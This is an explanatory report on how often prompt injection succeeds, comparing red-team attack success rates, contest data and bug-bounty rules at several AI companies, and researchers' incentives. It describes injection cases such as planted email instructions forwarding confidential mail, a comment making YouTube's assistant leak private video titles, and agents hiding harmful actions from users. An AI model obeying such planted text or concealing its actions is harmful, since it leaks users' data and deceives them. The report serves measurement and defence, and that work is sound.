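# What bug bounties and red-team reports show about how often prompt injection succeeds

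## Prompt injection and what a success rate counts

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an AI system reads makes the system act against the intentions of its user or operator. It is possible because a large language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page it opens as one stream of text. The model has no fully reliable way to tell an instruction it should follow from one that an attacker planted. The attack has become more dangerous as companies connect models to mailboxes, browsers and payment systems, because a model that follows a planted instruction can then take actions as well as produce text.

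Published figures on prompt injection seem to contradict each other. HackerOne (2025) runs bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. In October 2025 it announced that valid reports of prompt injection had risen 540% in a year. Nine months later, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5 with a *System Card* (2026), a document that reports the developer's test results. It listed no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards switched on. The Decoder covered the result in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

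Both figures can be correct, since they measure different things. HackerOne counted reports that its customers had accepted. That count doesn't show how many attacks people tried or how many failed, and it can grow simply because more people examine more products. Anthropic divided successes by attempts, in scenarios it chose, against one configuration of one product. HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* presents the same 540% increase as a surge in "attacks", which the company did not count.

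### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email, web page, file or tool result that an AI system later reads. For example, a stranger might email someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox each morning, and include a line of white text on a white background asking any AI assistant to recommend a certain restaurant in its summary. The injection has succeeded if the recommendation appears. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the system, for instance in the assistant's own chat box, to make it break the operator's rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to papers by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and by Greshake and colleagues in 2023.

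A restaurant tip does little damage, but attackers can use the same route to do more. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic describes an email disguised as a vendor's enquiry, containing an instruction to forward confidential messages to an outside address while the user waits for draft replies. The user is the victim and may never see the instruction, which is one reason most testing of agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) focuses on indirect injection.

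A jailbreak is an input with which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce content that its developer forbids. The techniques overlap with those of direct injection, but many bounty programs treat the two separately. Organisations also define prompt injection differently. Anthropic's system card limits the term to malicious instructions in tool results, so its figures exclude direct injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the security foundation OWASP counts any input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, including by producing harmful content. Many jailbreaks would therefore count as prompt injection under OWASP's definition, but none would under Anthropic's.

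The success rate of an attack depends on what was attacked. A deployed system is a product in real use, which includes the model, its tools and permissions, and safeguards such as classifiers that scan incoming text or a confirmation step before an action. An email assistant that can only read will at worst give its user a bad summary. If the same model can also send mail, the same planted line can make it send the contents of the mailbox to an attacker. Safeguards can also change the result. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with the model Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. All three rates are for the same model, but only a test with the safeguards that customers actually have can approximate the rate for the deployed product.

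### The parts of an attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it behaves more like a survival rate in a clinical trial than a fixed property of the system under attack. A survival rate means little until the reader knows who took part, how long the researchers followed them and what counted as survival. A report of an ASR needs to state the denominator, the attacker budget (the number of attempts allowed per scenario), the success criterion and the configuration tested. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the underlying model stays the same.

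The choice of denominator alone can change an attack success rate (ASR) fourfold. Dziemian and colleagues report on a public contest, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Dividing by tries gives an ASR of 3.2%, and dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. Both rates are valid, but each is biased. Dividing by submissions raises the rate because participants submitted what already looked promising, while dividing by tries counts every unsubmitted try as a failure although nobody judged it.

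A third choice is to count the scenarios in which at least one attack worked. A scenario is one test situation with a fixed user task, a place for the injected text and a harmful goal. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR in the contest, 0.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one working attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%. The 35% is the more relevant figure for a security team that wants to know whether a determined attacker can get through. The 0.5% is closer to what a team needs to estimate what share of a large number of attacks of mixed quality will succeed, although real attackers may be better or worse than the contestants.

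The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no clue that it had done so. In roughly 16% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent carried out the action, and in roughly 53% of those its reply also gave no clue, which gives the published ASR of 8.5%. Requiring concealment makes sense for a study of hidden attacks, but the 16% is the relevant number for a harm like deleted files, which telling the user does not undo.

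Whoever or whatever applies the criterion also makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect as a formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. The expected measured rate is then

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge more often mistakes failures for successes on the first system, and successes for failures on the second. At the low rates common in recent prompt-injection tests, false positives matter most. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge catches every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Programmatic checks of whether the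 agent sent the email or deleted the file reduce this risk, and both Gray Swan and Anthropic use them.

Success rates also depend on settings other than safeguards, such as whether the model reasons at length before acting, so a model's name is not enough to tell which rate applies. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with extended reasoning and 17.44% without it. In the company's browser tests, the rate was higher with extended reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

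### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again, so the budget often matters more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison that ignored this effect. An earlier jailbreak study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods against Meta's Llama 2 model. The first rate came from taking the best of 392 responses per request, and the second from a single response per request. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The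 gap between 89% and 31% may reflect a difference between the methods, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to the extra tries.

The formula describes one scenario with one fixed p. Applied to an average over many scenarios, it can go badly wrong. Imagine two systems:

- System A yields to 1% of attempts in every scenario.
- System B always yields in one scenario out of 100 and never yields in the other 99.

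Both systems have an ASR of 1% when every scenario gets the same number of attempts. But if the attacker gets 100 attempts per scenario, System A fails at least once in about 63% of scenarios, while System B fails in 1%, the same share as after the first attempt.

If the average success rate per attempt is p, then after k independent attempts on each scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one success lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, the share is highest when every scenario has the same success rate, and lowest when attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest. For an average rate of 1% and 100 attempts per scenario, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

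Real results fall between the extremes. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, in which Claude Opus 5 worked through a graphical interface. Without added safeguards and with extended reasoning on, the two ASRs were almost identical, but the coding set's successes, about 45 in total, were spread over 13 scenarios, while the computer-use set's, about 15, all came from one. An older benchmark result for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, also falls well short of the formula's prediction. The table compares the formula's predictions, calculated from the average rate, with the actual results.

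| Case | ASR per attempt | Attempts per scenario | At least one success, by the formula | At least one success, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (imaginary) | 1% | 100 | 63% | 63% |
| System B (imaginary) | 1% | 100 | 63% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use (Anthropic) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

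The computer-use row is based on only 14 scenarios. If they were a random sample, one failure among them would be compatible with a true share as high as about 34%, which is still only half of what the formula gives.

Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 different settings, collecting 49 responses per request under each. The settings included temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. The extra randomness made many of the easier requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, and many requests with a small chance on each try will succeed at least once in 49.

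Which of the two imaginary systems is safer depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one planted email to each of a million strangers does equally well against both. An attacker who targets one victim in one fixed situation can benefit from repeated attempts against System A, but they almost never help against System B. An attacker who can choose the situation would prefer System B, because the attack works every time once the weak scenario is known. The developer may also prefer System B, since it has only one weakness to fix.

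Attempts may also not be independent. Resending the same text adds nothing if the system always responds to it in the same way. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on the system's responses, may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. In that case, a formula that uses the first-attempt rate will understate the danger.

### When no attack succeeds

An attack may have a success rate above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. The usual way to bound the rate in this case is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a trial finds no instance of a side effect. After n independent trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n. If 300 independent attacks all fail, for example, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. The rule comes from the chance of n failures in a row, which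 is (1 − p)^n if the true success rate is p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that they resemble the cases the reader wants to apply the result to. It also assumes that the testers would have noticed a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical methods paper, therefore tells reviewers faced with a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

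The independence assumption is weakest for prompt-injection tests, because testers make many attempts on few scenarios. Suppose a tester picks 10 scenarios at random for System B and makes 100 attempts on each. There is a 90% chance that none of them is the one weak kind of scenario, in which case all 1,000 attempts fail. The rule of three with n = 1,000 then gives an upper limit of 0.3%, less than a third of System B's true rate of 1%. But the tester sampled only 10 scenarios, and zero successes in 10 gives an upper limit of about 26%.

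The same reasoning applies to the browser result for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic made 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. Treating every attempt as independent gives an upper limit of 0.23% per attempt. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts, and this is the safer figure to quote. Anthropic curated the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from the web pages its customers visit, so both limits apply only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test, not to kinds of attack its testers did not think of.

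### Four sources of evidence

Evidence on how often prompt injection works comes from four sources, which differ in how much of the success-rate calculation readers can do themselves.

Records of attacks outside tests show what attackers have done to real products, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of top risks, practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but there could also be few recorded cases because attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed.

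Red teams are people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent. When AI developers report their own red-team results, they usually include the attempts, scenarios and configurations, all of which they select.

Public attack competitions record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and they attract outsiders the developer did not pick. They also give attackers unusual help. In the Gray Swan contest, participants could read the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and warn against reading them as measures of security in real deployments.

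Bug bounties collect reports on deployed systems from people with a financial incentive to find flaws, but they provide no count of total attempts to use as a denominator. Drug safety researchers have long worked with similar data, the side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using such reporting rates to assign a frequency to a side effect. A count of bounty reports has the same defect, and it also depends on which flaws a program accepts.

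## What bounty programs accept and pay for

A bounty program's published total includes only findings that researchers have reported and the company has accepted. Both steps depend on the program's written rules, so the total reflects those rules as well as the number of flaws in the product.

### From an attempt to a counted report

A researcher might test an AI email assistant by sending planted instructions to her own account. If forty attempts fail and the forty-first makes the assistant forward a message to an outside address, no bounty record will include the forty failures. She may not report the success either, if she thinks the program would probably reject it, thinks the payment would not cover the hours a good report takes, or would rather publish the flaw herself.

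If she does report it, the company's staff check whether they already know of the flaw and whether the program covers this product and this kind of attack. They also try to reproduce the attack from her description. Researchers who report to Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, for example, include the ID of their conversation with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so that staff can assess the report quickly. Staff then rate the flaw's severity, which largely determines the payment. The order of the checks varies, and a report can fail at any of them.

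Microsoft may publicly credit a researcher whose report leads to a fix but earns no award, so a count of payments would miss some flaws that a count of fixes includes. Each report also needs a category. Microsoft asks submitters to state the type of issue, so the researcher chooses the first label.

Whether a bug counts as prompt injection can be debatable. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) disclosed a report about ChatGPT on the bounty platform Bugcrowd. The report's title attributes a leak of other users' health and personal data to prompt injection, but Uzonyi's summary describes a failure to keep different customers' data apart. OpenAI accepted the report and paid $2,000. A count of prompt injections based on report titles would include this one, but a count based on causes might not.

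Anthropic takes bounty reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, while Google and Microsoft run their own portals. HackerOne's totals can therefore include flaws in Anthropic's products, but they exclude reports sent through the other three companies' channels.

The whole path fits in one formula. If a program counts each flaw once, the expected number of valid reports is

valid reports = existing flaws × P(found) × P(reported if found) × P(accepted if reported)

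P(found) is the chance that at least one researcher finds a given flaw during the period. The other two probabilities describe the researcher's decision and the company's. All three are averages over flaws that may differ greatly. Only the first term, the number of flaws, describes the product alone, and it doesn't measure the share of attacks that succeed.

Suppose a company's AI products contain 300 flaws that let a planted instruction take effect. Researchers find 60 of them and report 30. The company accepts one in six of those reports, or 5. These numbers are invented, but the acceptance rate is realistic. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, about one in six of the first 140 or so reports on its generative AI products led the product team to make a change, a rate similar to that in its other bounty programs.

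If the company starts to accept less severe flaws and its acceptance rate rises from one in six to one in three, the 30 reports yield 10 valid ones instead of 5. The products still contain the same 300 flaws, and attacks on them succeed just as often. If researchers also respond to the wider rules by reporting 75% of what they find, the count rises to 15. The count can also stay flat while security improves. If the company fixes half its flaws but researchers find twice the share of those that remain, it still receives 5 valid reports under the original rules.

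Microsoft made changes of this kind in 2025. On 6 February it began paying for moderate-severity flaws in its Copilot bounty program and added Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) lists broader participation among the aims, so the changes may have raised all three probabilities. On 16 September the company removed the "model manipulation" category from the award table, which could lower the count. Anyone who compares Copilot reports from before and after these dates has to separate the effect of the rule changes from that of any change in the product.

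### The written rules of four companies

Press accounts of Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program seem to disagree about whether it covers prompt injection. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the program on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026) describes prompt injection as one of the program's main subjects.

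The two descriptions are compatible because Google pays for the harm an injection causes, not for the injection itself. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying findings: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

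Google's awards depend on the damage and the product. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports awards of up to $20,000 for flaws that allow harmful actions in flagship products, which bonuses can raise to $30,000. A leak of sensitive data can earn $15,000, while findings that enable phishing or model theft earn up to $5,000. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time the program launched, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

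Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules, last revised on 7 April 2026, exclude prompt injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker" and attacks that only reveal the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model. The rules do not mention jailbreaks by name, but a jailbreak that only produces forbidden content in the user's own chat will usually fall under the first exclusion, and Microsoft sends complaints about content to a separate reporting category. A flaw must be reproducible on the latest version of the product, but the rules set no minimum success rate.

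Copilot awards run from $250 to $30,000. The award table has no row for prompt injection, so the amount depends on how Microsoft classifies the resulting flaw. Information disclosure earns up to $12,000, for example, and "inference manipulation" up to $8,000. Within each class, the award also varies with the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. A moderate case of inference manipulation earns $1,000 with a high-quality report and $250 with a poor one.

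The rules can differ within one company. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a program for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, which reads a company's documents. Only participants in a live hacking event could enter. The program had the same exclusion for prompt injection as the consumer program, but it paid nothing for moderate flaws, which could earn $1,000 in the consumer program.

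OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security* reports that researchers previously needed an invitation. The program accepts what OpenAI calls third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. The announcement gives no award amounts.

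OpenAI also has an older Security Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of access to features or data beyond a user's permissions. Staff may move reports between the two programs. An injection that exposes someone else's data could plausibly belong in either, so a total for only one program might miss it.

The current rules of Anthropic's public bounty, published on 7 May 2026, cover vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes, and they do not mention prompt injection. A planted instruction that gets past a permission check in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, could qualify as a flaw in code, but one that only changes the wording of an answer probably could not. Researchers must supply a working demonstration, but the rules set no minimum success rate. The only award amount listed is $100, for some minor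 cases.

Anthropic handles jailbreaks in a separate program, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which looks for universal jailbreaks, general techniques that reliably get a model to break its developer's policies whatever the request. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one round, in which Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released, and a technique that worked on only one question would not qualify.

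| Program and date of rules | Does injection count by itself? | Jailbreaks | Minimum success rate | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | No, it must cause harm | Out of scope | None known | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | No, it must affect someone other than the attacker | Not named, but mostly out of scope in effect | None | $250 to $30,000 |
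| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 | No, same rule | Not named, but mostly out of scope in effect | None | $250 to $30,000, nothing for moderate flaws |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | No, it must cause a harmful action or a leak | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns | 50% | Not stated |
| Anthropic public bounty, May 2026 | Not named; the flaw must be in code or infrastructure | Out of scope | None | $100 for some minor cases, others not stated |
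| Anthropic model safety bounty, undated | Not its subject | Universal jailbreaks only | None, but the technique must be reliable | Up to $25,000 in one round |

### What the rules remove from the count

Bounty programs that require harm exclude injections that cannot reach a valuable tool. An email assistant that can only read mail may produce no valid reports, even if it obeys every planted instruction. Once it can also send mail, the same weakness becomes worth thousands of dollars, and reports will probably rise even though the model is no easier to fool. A bounty count therefore depends on both how easily planted text controls the model and what the model has permission to do. The count is useful for understanding damage, but it cannot give the success rate of injection.

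A minimum success rate excludes attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that works 10% of the time fails OpenAI's test, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 users could expect to take over about 100 of their agents if every agent read the message. The threshold applies to each attack separately, so a product with an overall ASR of 1% may still have a few attacks that work nearly every time and therefore qualify. Nobody can estimate a product's ASR from the reliability of accepted attacks, because the rule excludes the unreliable ones.

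Luck will also determine whether some attacks near the threshold are counted. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many times its staff try each attack. If they tried each one ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail about 17% of the time.

Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if the company can reproduce it. A count of paid reports therefore leaves out rediscoveries, which would help show how easy each flaw is to find. Suppose 50 researchers test a product with two flaws, and each researcher has a 40% chance of finding the easy one and a 2% chance of finding the hard one. On average, 20 researchers will find the easy flaw and one will find the hard flaw. The easy flaw is almost certain to add one report to the count, and the hard flaw has a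 64% chance of doing so, so the two look similar in the count even though a criminal is far more likely to find the easy one.

Companies also exclude weaknesses they already know about. Google (2023) applied this rule to AI flaws in an earlier version of its bounty. Microsoft goes further and excludes whole categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic tells researchers that it is working on a general fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Accepted reports could therefore fall once a company starts work on a fix, even though attackers can still use the weakness.

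Anthropic also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. For ordinary software, this prevents a researcher from splitting one bug into ten reports. The rule is harder to apply to prompt injection. Two attacks on the same agent may use different documents and tools, but both work because the model treats planted text as an instruction. Staff could reasonably count them as one flaw or two.

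Changes in reporting channels can also affect a bounty's total. Anthropic has closed a separate vulnerability disclosure program and now directs all new reports to its bounty, so the bounty's total may rise just because it includes reports that used to go elsewhere.

### Safety issues, security issues and average payouts

Older figures come from programs with a different mix of rules. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024), which draws on data from June 2023 to August 2024, classed 55% of reported AI vulnerabilities as AI safety issues. The announcement of the report does not define the term, but in the industry it usually means harmful or offensive output rather than unauthorised access to data or systems. If HackerOne used it that way, that 55% consisted of issues of a kind that the main public programs of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly exclude.

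The remaining 45% is not a count of prompt injections either, because security issues in AI products include ordinary web flaws, such as a missing permission check. Some companies would also classify prompt injection as a safety issue, as OpenAI does by accepting it in its Safety Bug Bounty. The 2024 split shows only how customers' reports fell into HackerOne's categories, so it cannot be used to calculate the share that were prompt injections.

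Average payouts have a similar problem with denominators. Google (2025) reported that it received over 150 reports and paid more than $55,000 in the first year of its AI bounties, or roughly $370 per report. At one live hacking event on products built on language models, it received 35 reports and paid more than $87,000, or about $2,500 per report. By these averages, flaws found at the event look almost seven times as valuable.

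Much of that gap may come from rejected reports. If Google paid only for the one in six that led to improvements, the $55,000 went to about 25 reports at $2,200 each, close to the event's average. At a later AI event, according to TechRadar, 70 valid reports earned $400,000, or about $5,700 each. A rise in the average can reflect more serious flaws, higher award levels or stricter selection, and it doesn't show how many attempts the researchers needed.

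### The YouTube dispute and the case for narrow rules

A dispute from May 2026 was about whether a successful injection had caused the kind of harm that counts as a security bug. The target was Ask Studio, an AI assistant that summarises viewers' comments for YouTube channel owners. javoriuski (2026) reports in *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos* that an instruction planted in a comment could make the assistant add a stranger's message to its summary. The researcher found wording that worked after "a few attempts" and reported it to Google. Google replied that the attack "required social engineering", meaning that the attacker would have to trick a person, and that it would not track the issue as a security bug.

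The researcher then built a more serious version. Ask Studio can see a channel's private videos, and the new comment made it produce a link containing the title of one of them. When the channel's owner clicked the link, the title went to the researcher's server. The demonstration leaked only titles, but a title can reveal an unannounced project. According to the researcher, who is also the source for Google's reason, the company again decided that this was not a bug.

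The researcher's argument seems stronger than Google's, though Google's has some force because nothing leaks unless the owner clicks the link, as in ordinary phishing. The researcher argues that the owner never has to trust a stranger or even see the comment. The injection gives the link credibility by placing it in a reply from Google's own assistant, which the owner has good reason to trust. Google also pays for some findings that enable phishing, so a resemblance to phishing cannot be the whole explanation. The product was not an obvious obstacle either, since Google lists youtube.com among the domains its general bounty program covers.

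A researcher found a working injection in a deployed system and reported it twice, but it added nothing to the number of valid reports. OpenAI's rules cover text that tricks a victim's agent into leaking sensitive information, so a similar finding might have counted there if it worked often enough.

Companies have practical reasons for narrow rules. Staff have to read every report, and AI tools have made reports easy to write. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) links Google's recent changes to a surge in AI-generated reports and notes that the Internet Bug Bounty, an industry-wide program, temporarily stopped taking submissions. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program. The surge involves software flaws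 of every kind, but a team that handles thousands of weak reports has less time for prompt injections too. Anthropic requires a working demonstration in direct response to this surge, and its rules let staff close theoretical or false reports that an AI system or automated scanner produced.

Requiring a minimum success rate also saves staff work. If an attack succeeds half the time, staff have a 94% chance of seeing it work at least once in four tries. If it succeeds 10% of the time, they need 22 tries for a 90% chance, and even after 22 failures they couldn't be sure the report was wrong.

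The other reason is that a bounty program exists to get flaws fixed. OpenAI will consider findings outside its listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A missing permission check meets the second condition because an engineer can add the check. A phrase that makes a model misbehave in one conversation often does not, because blocking it leaves countless variations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google similarly considers a bounty the wrong format for content problems and asks people to report them with the tools inside its products.

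Saving money does not seem to be the main motive, at least at Google. The company's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives a record total of more than $17 million in awards across all its programs, and ThaiCERT reports that Google expects to pay more in 2026.

Researchers object that a rule meant to manage workload can also determine whether anyone fixes a working attack. Uzonyi alleges that OpenAI's bounty process mishandled his report before reopening and accepting it. In 2024 the researcher behind the security blog Embrace The Red found that a planted instruction could make Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, send a user's data to an outsider. *Google AI Studio data exfiltration now fixed* recounts that Google's official reporting channel gave no date for a fix. The researcher then tagged a Google employee in a public post, and the company fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

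## Who looks for flaws and how rewards steer them

Bug bounty researchers choose targets based on expected pay, competition, their own skills and what interests them. The number of reports a company receives therefore depends on how much attention researchers give its product as well as how vulnerable the product is. That number can double even if the company changes neither the product nor the bounty rules.

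### How researchers choose a target

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 56 bounty hunters, who listed everything that influenced them. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated the resulting 54 factors, and 24 hunters also gave interviews. When choosing between programs, hunters cared most about scope, followed by the expected reward, the table of awards for each type of flaw, and familiarity with the technology.

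The ratings produce a weight for each factor. The chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Scope has a weight of 0.156 and reward 0.120, so hunters rank scope above reward only about 57% of the time. They rank scope above the age of a program, which has a weight of 0.023, about 87% of the time.

Hunters care about scope partly because it affects their chance of earning anything. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope, since more products should contain more flaws. Three looked mainly at the awards for low- and medium-severity flaws because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. The program with the largest advertised award may therefore not attract the most work. In a hypothetical case, a 1% chance of a $20,000 award for 40 hours of work pays an average of $5 an hour, while a 30%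 chance of $1,000 for 10 hours pays an average of $30 an hour.

Eight interviewees said that money was not their main motive, and one looked for programs that pay nothing because flaws are easier to find there. Hunters rated learning as the second most important benefit of the work, after money. Four interviewees said that hunters take an attack from a published report and try it on other programs. If they do the same with prompt injection, one published technique could produce reports at several companies at once, even though the products were just as vulnerable before it was published.

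### What happened when Google raised its awards

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) measured how security researchers responded when Google changed its awards, whereas interviews show what researchers say they respond to. The paper uses Google's internal records, and most of its authors work at the company.

In July 2024 Google raised awards in its main bounty program, by up to about 200% for the top tier, which covers its most sensitive products. The maximum award rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while awards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Google had barely changed the amounts since 2013.

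Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, leaving out those from live events and special grants. They compared these with 367 flaws from two other Google programs whose award rules had not changed. They ended the main analysis in December 2024 because AI tools and higher awards at other companies would have confused the results for 2025.

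The table shows the average number of flaws per month. Elasticity is the percentage change in flaws divided by the percentage change in the average award paid. The monthly figures for the top tier are calculated from the changes that Wang and colleagues report.

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Change | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | 0.24 |
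| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | 1.34 |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about tenfold | 7.24 |
| Comparison programs | 14.9 | 16.5 | +11% | 0.14 |

An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the average award is associated with about 20% more flaws. The response was far stronger in the top tier, but that estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 32.4, because it rests on about 6 flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after.

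The evidence that higher awards caused the increase is stronger for valuable flaws than for the total. A regression discontinuity test, which looks for a sudden jump at the moment of a change, found a jump of about 2.3 top-tier flaws a month in July 2024 but no statistically significant jump in the total. When Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own program that October, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rises in top-tier and high-merit flaws remained.

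Researchers seem to have shifted their effort among Google's products. The share of flaws in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from about 29% to 14%. Some of this drop may come from relabelling, since Google also redrew the product categories in its award table in July 2024. The rise in high-merit reports does not depend on those categories, but it does depend on the judgement of Google's reviewers.

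Average payouts are a poor guide here too. In the comparison programs, the average award per flaw rose 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although their award rules stayed much the same.

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported to the program before July 2024, from newcomers. Veterans found more top-tier and high-merit flaws than before, which suggests they could have found such flaws earlier but did not think the work paid enough. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them found many more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group came from another Google program.

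Wang and colleagues suggest two kinds of researcher. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and go where the pay is best, while incidental researchers report what they happen to notice and hardly respond to higher awards. The productive newcomers may have been professionals who left other companies' programs, but Google's records don't show whether they were. If they were, those companies would have received fewer reports for reasons unrelated to their products.

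The study covers software flaws in general, so its elasticities should not be applied to prompt injection, but the basic mechanism is probably the same. If a company pays more for injections that leak private data, skilled researchers will spend more time on them and serious reports will rise, even if the attack success rate stays the same. The effect could be larger than for other flaws because trying an injection takes little more than ordinary language, so more people can respond to a higher award. It could also be smaller because demonstrating a data leak can still require a specialist.

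### Why a new AI product draws a burst of reports

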